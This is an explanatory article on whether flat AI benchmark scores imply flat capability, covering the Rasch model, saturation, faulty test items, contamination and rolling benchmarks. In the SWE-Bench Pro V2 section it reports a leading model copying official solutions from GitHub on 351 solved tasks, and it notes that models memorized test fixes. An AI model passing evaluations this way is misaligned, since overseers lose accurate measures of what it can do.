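# Do flat benchmark scores mean flat AI capability when the tests change?

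## How a score can stay flat while capability rises

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) compares benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to human exams, because the benchmarks consist of questions with presumably definite answers. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice items on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, and developers quote such scores when they release a model.

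The best scores on a benchmark sometimes stop rising because the models have stopped improving. But a score also depends on how hard the items are, on the test conditions and, for some benchmarks, on the people who judge the answers. If any of these changes while the models improve, the score may stay flat.

Capability is how well a system can do a specified kind of task under specified conditions, and nobody observes it directly. Inferring it from a test score takes more theory than measuring a table with a stick, so the comparison of benchmarks to measuring sticks in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is only partly apt. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on some view of what it means to be capable at the task. They find that most AI evaluations rely on the oldest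 such view, classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error, and a model's capability is its average performance on the questions in the test.

That definition causes problems when the questions change. If capability is the average score on this year's questions, a harder set next year lowers every model's "capability" even though no model has changed. Describing progress across changing tests requires separating the model's effect on the score from that of the questions.

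### Capability minus difficulty

The simplest way to do so comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It places models and items on one scale. A model has a capability, an item has a difficulty, and only the gap between them matters:

chance of solving the item = 1 / (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so an item's difficulty is the capability at which a system solves it half the time. Each further unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use this formula to estimate the difficulty of items in 25 popular benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,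 apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, adding a number for each benchmark that sets how steeply its score rises with capability.

Suppose an older model has capability 0 and takes a test made of items of difficulty 0. It scores 50%. A year later a newer model has capability 1, but by then the test consists of items of difficulty 1, and the newer model also scores 50%. The full set of results would look like this:

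| | Old items (difficulty 0) | New items (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (capability 0) | 50% | 27% |
| Newer model (capability 1) | 73% | 50% |

A chart of published scores shows only the two 50% scores. The other two cells would show the progress, since the newer model would have scored 73% on the old items and the older model 27% on the new ones, but often nobody has run those tests.

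The two scores of 50 also fit other histories. Perhaps neither the model nor the items changed, or perhaps the newer model is worse, at capability −1, and the new items are easier by the same amount. Since the score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, a series of scores alone cannot show which of the two changed, or whether either did. Ho and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they fit their statistical model to data. Adding one constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the fit equally good, so they set the zero by convention at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. To tell these histories apart, testers need something that stays the same from one measurement to the next. It can be an anchor item, which the test's makers keep unchanged in both versions, or a frozen model, which its developer no longer alters and testers can run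 again later. Estimating capabilities and difficulties from such overlaps is called linking, and it has its own methods and problems.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items. The test distribution is this mix of difficulties, and the score is the average chance of success over it. The same improvement can therefore raise scores by very different amounts on two benchmarks where the older model scores 50%. If all items have difficulty 0, a rise in capability from 0 to 1 lifts the score by 23 points. If half the items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, the same rise lifts it by only 5 points, from 50% to 55%, because the older model already solved nearly all the easy items and the newer one still fails most of the hard ones.

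The model's weakness is that it represents capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what an AI model can do, and say they use one for simplicity. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which combines images and text. A flat average can hide gains in one skill that are offset by losses in another. If half of a test's items draw on one skill and half on another, and an AI model gains one unit on the first skill while losing one on the second, it scores 73% and 27% on the halves and its overall score stays at 50%. Reporting that "capability is flat" would describe that change poorly.

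### The inference from a flat score, step by step

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply a method from psychological testing that suits this problem. They argue that a benchmark result supports a claim about anything beyond the test only when combined with further assumptions, so anyone making such a claim should state those assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and limit the claim to what the evidence supports. Following the testing theorist Michael Kane, they compare the assumptions to spans of a bridge from the score to the conclusion. One failed assumption can be enough to undermine the inference, even if the others hold.

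For the step from "the score is flat" to "capability is flat", the spans are these:

1. The score can still respond to a change in capability.
2. The items are as hard as they were before.
3. The environment and the test conditions are the same.
4. The judge or the rival is the same, where the score depends on one.
5. Chance variation is small compared with the change that one wants to rule out.
6. Therefore, if the score has not moved, capability on this kind of task has not moved by much.

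A score barely responds to capability gains when a benchmark's items are far too easy or far too hard for the models taking it. Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score it can register, which may be below 100% if some items are faulty. Near the ceiling, even large gains in capability raise the score only slightly. On items of difficulty 0, for example, moving from capability 4 to capability 5 raises it from 98.2% to 99.3%. Scores are just as insensitive at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, early OpenAI models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

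Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, shows that a few points near the bottom of the scale can reflect a large difference in capability. According to the University of Sydney (2026), when the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, a stronger model from the same company, scored 8%. If all the items were equally hard and there were no lucky guesses, the formula would put the models 1.1 units apart, slightly more than the distance between 50% and 73%, even though their scores look almost the same on a chart from 0 to 100.

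A score can also miss gains in the middle of the difficulty range if the benchmark has no items there. Sun and colleagues placed the items of 25 benchmarks on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and looked for stretches with no items. In 8 of the benchmarks, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. In AIME24, which pools the 30 questions from the two 2024 exams of an American mathematics contest, the widest gap covered 18% of the scale, and the five widest together covered about half. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the largest gap, then in the worst case no amount of repeated testing will reveal the improvement. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, where a rise in capability improves the odds of success on every item and so always has some effect on the expected score. How often real training produces gains confined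 to such a narrow stretch is an open question.

Test items can become harder without anyone intending it. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into a thousand classes, using the original method for collecting images. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, while their ranking stayed intact. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the pictures. If a better model had been tested only on the new set, comparing its score with older models' scores on the original set would have hidden part of its improvement.

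The conditions of a test are everything around the items, including the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how a model generates text, the tools and time it may use, and, for tasks on live websites, the websites themselves. Jo and Wilson stress that changes to these conditions, unlike random error, push results in one direction, so averaging over more questions will not cancel them. For example, a newer model with a tighter time limit may get the same score as its predecessor.

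Some benchmarks have no answer key and rely on people's votes instead. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and may reject both as bad. The share of comparisons in which voters rejected both answers barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models improved so much over that period that an average model from the end would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the start. Voters had become harder to please. For fourteen pairs of models that had not changed, the rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

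Finally, a score can stay flat by chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual formula for the standard error of a score, the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. For a score of 50% on 30 items, the size of AIME24, the standard error is 9 percentage points. If a model of capability 0 and a successor of capability 0.5 each make one attempt at their own set of 30 items of difficulty 0, the successor scores 12 points higher on average, but about one time in five it scores no higher. Repeated attempts reduce the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the noise from which 30 questions the setters chose.

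More items would help with that, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that larger item pools and tighter error bars only sharpen the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own questions. They don't show whether that performance carries over to the ability people had in mind. This is why the conclusion in the list is limited to "this kind of task". Whether any capability exists apart from a set of tasks is a separate, contested question.

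If a benchmark's items became harder, a flat score no longer supports the conclusion that capability stood still, but it does not by itself support the conclusion that capability rose. That would require knowing how much harder the items became, or having some other measurement of capability.

### What "flat" means on different kinds of benchmark

Which premise deserves suspicion first depends on how the benchmark works.

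A fixed benchmark keeps the same items, so their difficulty should not drift, and the main worry is whether the score can still change. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems attainable. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, which may come from a real limit of current models, noise, or defects in the benchmark. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks showed saturation. They admit that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart because good estimates of the noise and the highest attainable score are rare.

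Flat lines on fixed benchmarks also often end because developers stop reporting the scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score at all. It adds that developers may also drop a benchmark for reasons of cost or image. The meaning of a flat line also depends on what the chart plots. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits its growth curves to the running maximum, which is the best score any model has reached so far. The running maximum cannot fall, so a flat stretch means that no model broke the record, and it would look the same if every new model had done worse than the last.

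The makers of a rolling benchmark regularly replace its items, often to stay ahead of contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. The score depends on the gap between the models' capability and the test's difficulty, so a flat score means that the gap stayed constant. Some designs nearly guarantee a flat score. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each candidate question on leading AI models and discarded those that a model answered correctly. A new exam built this way every year would start with low scores every year, however much the models had improved. But models aren't always improving steadily when the score on a changing test is flat. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes "dynamic" benchmarks, in which researchers alternate between training models and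 collecting new examples that the models get wrong, so the test gets harder as the models improve. The institute's researchers proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds.

A relative rating compares a model with other models rather than with test items of fixed difficulty. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes one such system, in which people vote between two models' answers. A model's rating is 1000 plus 400 times the difference between its estimated strength and the average strength of all models in the arena. If two models write in a similar style and one leads by 100 points, voters should prefer it 64% of the time. If every model's strength rises by the same amount, the average rises with it and no rating changes. If the average rises by 0.25 while one model's strength stays the same, that model loses 100 points. So when a company's latest model always has about the same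 rating, the company has kept pace with the field, but we can't tell from the rating whether the field is improving quickly or not at all.

Such ratings come from chess, where there is evidence that a relative rating can keep a steady meaning over decades. Regan, Macieja and Haworth compared players' ratings with a computer's analysis of their moves and found that the relation between the two had stayed nearly constant since the 1970s. Showing this required a measure from outside the pool of players, which the computer's analysis provided.

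### Rising scores

Anything that can hold a score down while capability rises can also push a score up when capability hasn't risen. An unchanged model that scored 50% last year would score 73% on items that are one unit easier. A longer time limit or a more lenient judge has a similar effect, and developers have less reason to look for the cause when a score goes up.

Contamination is the best-known case. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a score as the sum of a model's unobserved quality, a systematic bias and random noise, and counts contamination as part of the bias. A model that has memorized answers scores above its real level, which makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose that a model of capability 0 has memorized a fifth of a test whose items all have difficulty 0. It gets that fifth right and half of the rest, so it scores 60%. The makers then replace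 the leaked items with new ones of the same difficulty. A successor with capability 0.4 that has memorized nothing also scores 60%. The score stays flat even though the successor is more capable, because memorization inflated the earlier score.

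## Scores that can no longer move: ceilings, floors and faulty questions

Noise hides a gain in capability more easily when scores are already near 100%. Suppose a model and a successor that is one unit more capable each attempt 100 items of equal difficulty. If the older model's capability equals the items' difficulty, it scores 50% on average and its successor scores 73%. The standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 23 points. If the older model starts three units above the items' difficulty, the same improvement raises the average score from 95.3% to 98.2%. Chance alone could easily produce this gain of 2.9 points, because the standard error is about 2.5 points. Testers would need nearly nine times as many items to detect it as clearly as the 23-point gain.

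The improvement near the top is large when measured by failures, which fell from about five items in 100 to about two. But further progress can show only on the few items that models still fail. If those items have wrong answer keys or unfair tests, better models will keep failing them.

Scores can quickly leave the middle range, where a benchmark is most sensitive. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz about everyday life in Taiwan, limited to the 1,696 questions that at least one of seven openly available models got wrong. Those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%, with a median of about 54%. Within six weeks the leading models had passed 74.6%, and the best score is now 91.6%. Some of that jump probably comes from testing stronger models than the original seven rather than from six weeks of progress.

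### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on their 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then defined a saturation index as e^(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and 0.02 when the gap is two standard errors. They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine benchmarks reached that level, and 14 of them exceeded 0.9.

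The index depends only on the gap, so it leaves out the other half of their definition of saturation, which is that scores must be close to the ceiling. Five models bunched at 40% get about as high an index as five bunched at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task.

The count of 29 also depends on how they estimated the noise. They used the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. On a benchmark of 500 items with a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 85%, this gives an index of 0.77, which counts as highly saturated. The usual standard error would give 0.003. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of items, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92). Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation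 categories, though most moved only to a neighbouring one. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

To find out what delays saturation, the researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, including age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions. Age and size were the most consistent predictors. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions shrink the standard error, which lowers the saturation index for any given gap. Benchmarks built by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age.

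Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this result is weak evidence.

Saturation is often good news, because if a benchmark's questions are sound, near-top scores from every leading model show that models have learned to do that kind of task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the prime example, and adds that many other text-only tests with easily graded answers are also saturated. Scores on such a test are flat because they can barely rise any further, so they don't measure progress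 on harder problems.

### Ceilings below 100%

Fitting an S-shaped curve to a benchmark's record scores and seeing where it levels off can put the ceiling in the wrong place. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits such curves to scores up to December 2025 and gets ceilings of 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a coding test. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, above the fitted ceiling. With only seven to ten record scores per benchmark, a fitted curve tends to level off just above the point where the records last slowed down, so it can't show whether the test or the models caused the slowdown.

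The alternative is to inspect the questions. The best-documented attempt concerns SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a human fixed it. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

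Scores rose quickly at first, but more slowly in late 2025. The median forecaster in an AI Digest survey had expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doubted that faulty problems were holding scores at 80%. Other analyses had put the share of faulty problems at 5% to 10%, and the models Epoch had run had between them solved 87% of the problems at least once. The remaining explanations were real shortcomings in the models or chance. Chance is a weak explanation, because the standard error of a score near 80% on 500 problems is less than 2 points.

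OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three, so models often fixed the described bug but still failed.

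By that count about 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% looked very close to the ceiling. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

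Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, against 80.8% for Anthropic's previous best model, so 84% wasn't a ceiling. Even if all its failures were among the 82 faulty problems, it passed at least 51 of them.

It could have done so in several ways. Some of the problems may have been unfair but still solvable by a model that guesses well what a project's maintainers would want. Or the model may have remembered what the hidden tests required. OpenAI had seen this in its own GPT-5.2, which recalled from a project's release notes that a certain parameter existed, although the problem description did not ask for it. To check for memorization, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix, then removed suspicious problems. At Anthropic's reference setting, the new model's lead over its predecessor shrank by at most 3.5 points, leaving a lead of more than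 9 points on SWE-bench Verified. This is fairly good evidence that copying does not explain most of the gain, but weaker evidence against subtler help from memory, since a model can know what a test expects without reproducing the fix.

Epoch was probably right that the models still had room to improve in late 2025. The score could still move, as it rose 13 points between two of Anthropic's models. The share of faulty problems remains in dispute. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives an error rate of 5% to 10%. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines the reverse error, code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would reject. For its main analysis, METR, which evaluates AI models, assumed that the tests never reject a fix that maintainers would accept. It considered this fairly reasonable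 because people had screened the problems. OpenAI had published its audit only two weeks before METR's paper.

### Repairing the test

SWE-Bench Pro soon had the same problem. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best score again exceeded the share of sound tasks, partly because faults can favour the model. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

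An estimate of how many items are broken therefore doesn't directly give the highest possible score. Repairing the items and testing again gives better evidence. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89. When a hidden test required something the instructions left out, they added it to the instructions and didn't change the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions.

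One task asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but models following the instructions reported "Sample.app". No model had solved this task before the repair, and all five systems solved it once the instructions said to drop ".app". Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had been failed by every earlier set-up. The grading software had also wrongly rejected solutions in 44 runs by two models, because the model had edited a file that the software also had to change. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks (99.4%).

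Flaws in the test thus caused most of the late failures on the original version. The repairs can't rule out that models had memorized some solutions during training, since the projects' code was public before the models existed. But the researchers did stop models from copying solutions from GitHub, a website that hosts code, by blocking the site. Before the block, one leading model with internet access had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the site blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

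Faulty tasks no longer hold down scores on the repaired benchmark, and the best models have reached its ceiling. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences among the strongest systems "are not capability differences", though it would be safer to say that the benchmark can't show whether these systems differ in capability. A high average can hide a large gap on hard tasks. In their data, GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of all tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%, but on the 51 hardest tasks Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. On the other 591 they were about level. The researchers picked the hard tasks partly because models had failed them, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even these tasks don't separate the top four systems. A similar shortage of hard enough tasks contributes to the wide error bars on METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task AI models can complete.

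Multiple-choice tests have faulty items too. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an audit of 1,682 multiple-choice questions about software from a benchmark called APTBench. In 727 of them (43.2%), the official answer was either wrong or not the only correct one. In one question, options A and C were identical, but only A was marked correct. A perfect model that picked between them at random would lose the point half the time.

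Such faults often go unnoticed while models are weak, because a model that can't solve a task fails it whether or not the grading is fair. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Problems with the tasks came to light as scores neared the top, and the researchers corrected them in a new version. There is therefore reason to distrust the last few points below 100%, because by the time models score that high, a large share of the remaining failures may be caused by errors in the test.

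### Floors and all-or-nothing scoring

Gains are as hard to detect near the bottom of the scale as near the top. A one-unit gain that lifts a score from 1.8% to 4.7% adds 2.9 percentage points, the same as one that lifts it from 95.3% to 98.2%. On multiple-choice tests with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from random guessing, and lucky guesses add noise.

A score that has stayed near zero can rise suddenly. In the AI Digest survey, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2% when forecasting began. By the end of 2025 it had reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. If all the problems were equally hard, that would be a gain of 3.5 units of capability. Nobody would have noticed an equally large gain that ended at 2%, because the score would have risen only from less than 0.1%.

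All-or-nothing scoring makes floors lower and longer. On SWE-bench Verified a model gets credit only if every test passes, so a solution that satisfies nine tests out of ten earns the same zero as an empty file. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model must get all of them right, and that its chance of success is the same on each step and independent of the others. The chance of completing the task is then the chance for one step raised to the tenth power:

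| Success on one step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each requiring ten correct steps. A model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy on each step has made great progress, but its score would rise only from about zero to about three. Improving from 70% to 90% would raise its score by another 32 points.

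This was the central issue in a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. They collected many examples of scores that stayed near the floor as models grew and then rose sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict rule but used many more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance.

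Wei replied that for many tasks the strict rule measures what people care about, since a sum that is wrong by one digit is still wrong. A flat line near zero does correctly show that a model can't finish a ten-step job, but it shows almost nothing about whether models are getting closer to finishing it. Partial credit or easier versions of the task would measure that progress far better.

### What the transcripts of solved items reveal

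Even when a benchmark is saturated, each attempt leaves a transcript of the model's reasoning, messages and tool use. Two models that solve the same problem may approach it differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether such differences reveal how capable a model is.

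The researchers simulated saturation with existing models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used seven or eight from one half-year as references to predict the capabilities of eight models from the next. They did this for late 2025 and for early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers used the harder items only to measure the new models' actual capabilities, with a statistical method from the same family as the Rasch model. The prediction methods received only transcripts of saturated items that the new model had solved, so they had no pattern of right and wrong answers to use.

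The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model judged which of two transcripts showed more capability. The researchers turned these judgments into estimates using the reference models, whose capabilities they knew. The other methods used simple features such as length, a numerical summary of the text, or grades that a language model gave each transcript separately. A baseline assigned every new model the average capability of the reference models, since a perfect score on saturated items gives no reason to prefer any other number.

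Pairwise judging reduced the mean squared error from the baseline's 1.37 to 0.26. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 1.2 units of capability for the baseline and 0.5 for pairwise judging. The other three methods had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and their overall advantage over the baseline was not statistically reliable. Pairwise judging did best in coding, where it reduced the mean squared error from 2.14 to 0.14. Its improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

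The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the baseline assumes that new models are no better on average than those of the previous half-year. Extending the recent trend would probably beat that baseline. The result does show that transcripts contain information that the scores have lost. Much of it is in the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning, the error roughly tripled in coding and more than tripled in science and cybersecurity. This is a practical problem because companies often keep the reasoning of their best models private. Still, with all reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline for each of six private models in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

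Pairwise judging failed on the first reasoning models, which entered the comparison in early 2025. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. For three ordinary models from that period, the method predicted mathematical capability with an error of 0.24. For five reasoning models the error was 6.20, and the judge placed them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. A gap of 2.5 units is the difference between scoring 50% and 92%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the transcripts was at most part of the problem.

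The method likely failed because the reasoning models solved easy problems in a way that no longer matched what the judge had learned to associate with capability. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to have been the cause, because in the main experiment the method did not get worse as new models pulled further ahead of the references. Anyone relying on the method in early 2025 would have missed most of one of the largest jumps on record.

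### A flat line at 40%

Saturation can explain a flat line near a benchmark's ceiling, but not one at 40%. If the items are equally hard, a model at 40% is on a steep part of the curve relating score to capability, and one more unit of capability would raise its score to 64%. Faulty items could hold the score at 40% only if about 60% of all items were impossible to pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and some of those were too easy rather than impossible. A test made up of very easy and very hard items could keep the score near 40% for a while, but the results for individual items would then show successive models solving the same easy ones and failing nearly all the rest.

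Low scores have also risen with better models. GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace connections through a very long text. On its longest problems of one type, Anthropic reported 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the earlier score reflected a limit of the model, not the test.

Sometimes the simplest check is to have people try the questions. Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, and a rough trial suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. If scores on such a test stayed at 40% for a year, the models might have stopped improving, or the questions or test conditions might have become harder, but the scores would not have hit a ceiling.

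## New questions on an old benchmark

Benchmark makers replace questions when models can solve them or the answers have leaked into training data. Forecasting benchmarks constantly need new questions because events settle the old ones. Each replacement weakens the comparison with earlier scores, since the new questions may be harder or easier.

### How rolling benchmarks change

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions in six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. Many questions draw on recent material such as school mathematics contests, news articles and film synopses. The maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, replacing the whole test in about six months. They keep each new batch private for its first month.

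The maintainers choose which tasks to update mainly by age and by how easy they are for current models, and they loosely aim for the best models to solve 30% to 70% of each task. If they succeed, a flat top score over several years will reflect their updates more than the models' capability.

White and colleagues also measured how the difficulty changed. After two updates, the average score of the models that had taken every version was about 1.2% lower, although their ranking had barely changed. The models were the same, so the drop came from the questions. The updates had added 90 questions and replaced another 132, so about a fifth of the test was new. If the rest changed in the same way, a complete refresh would lower an unchanged model's score by about five points. This is a rough extrapolation from two updates, but that drop would be nearly as large as the best model's six-point lead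 over the runner-up at the time.

LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a programming benchmark that keeps its old problems and adds new ones. The researchers collected 511 problems from three contest websites and recorded the date of each contest, so testers can give a model only the problems that appeared after its cutoff, the date its training data end. To limit the difficulty, they left out contests for advanced programmers and problems with very high difficulty ratings. They labelled the rest easy, medium or hard using the websites' ratings.

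The labels allow a rough check for drift in difficulty. Of the problems from May to August 2023, 22% were hard, compared with 25% of those from September 2023 to May 2024. The share of easy problems stayed at about 35%. So the mix was fairly steady in the first year, at least by the websites' standards.

But models with different cutoffs may still take different tests. *CurveShift* (2026), which analyses the results of 66 models on LiveCodeBench, points out that giving each model only problems newer than itself leaves scores exposed to any change in the kinds of problems that contests set. The restriction also leaves only about 15% of the results. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead merges LiveCodeBench results from different periods "under the assumption of difficulty invariance", meaning that the problems stay equally hard.

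*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tests that assumption on the benchmark it introduces, SWE-bench-Live, a rolling set of software problems from GitHub. One unchanged system, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted problems from five successive quarters. Its success rate dipped slightly in late 2024 and then recovered, with no clear trend, so the newer problems were no harder for this system. However, most of the problems were older than the model, which may have seen some of the solutions in training. If memory did help it with the older problems, the newer ones must have been somewhat easier for the success rate to stay the same.

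Adding new questions of the same difficulty protects a benchmark against leaks but not against saturation. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, gives a best score of 90.5% in September 2026. The company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. The makers of a rolling benchmark have to raise its difficulty to keep it useful for the strongest models, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

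### A changing mix of easy and hard questions

The total score can stay flat even when models improve on every category of question. Suppose a test has only easy and hard questions. An older model solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and a newer model solves 90% and 40%. If the share of easy questions falls from 75% to 50% between the older model's test and the newer model's, both models score 65%.

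The older model's score on the old test is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65%. The newer model's score on the new test is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65%. The other two combinations reveal the progress:

| | Old mix (75% easy) | New mix (50% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 65% | 50% |
| Newer model | 77.5% | 65% |

The newer model scores 12.5 points higher on the old mix and 15 points higher on the new one. The second gain is larger because the hard questions, where the model improved most, count for more in the new mix. Either figure fairly describes the progress, as long as both models are tested on the same mix. On the Rasch scale, the newer model gained 0.8 units on the easy questions and 1.0 on the hard ones, a substantial improvement that a chart can fail to show.

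The mix of questions can also raise scores when the model has not improved. If the older model took a test with 90% easy questions, it would score 74%, nine points more than before.

When a benchmark's makers publish separate scores for easy and hard questions, anyone can recalculate the total using the same mix of easy and hard questions each time. Demographers adjust death rates for age in the same way when they compare two populations. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to LiveCodeBench, favours ratings that account for each problem's difficulty, because plain success rates can mislead about what models are good at.

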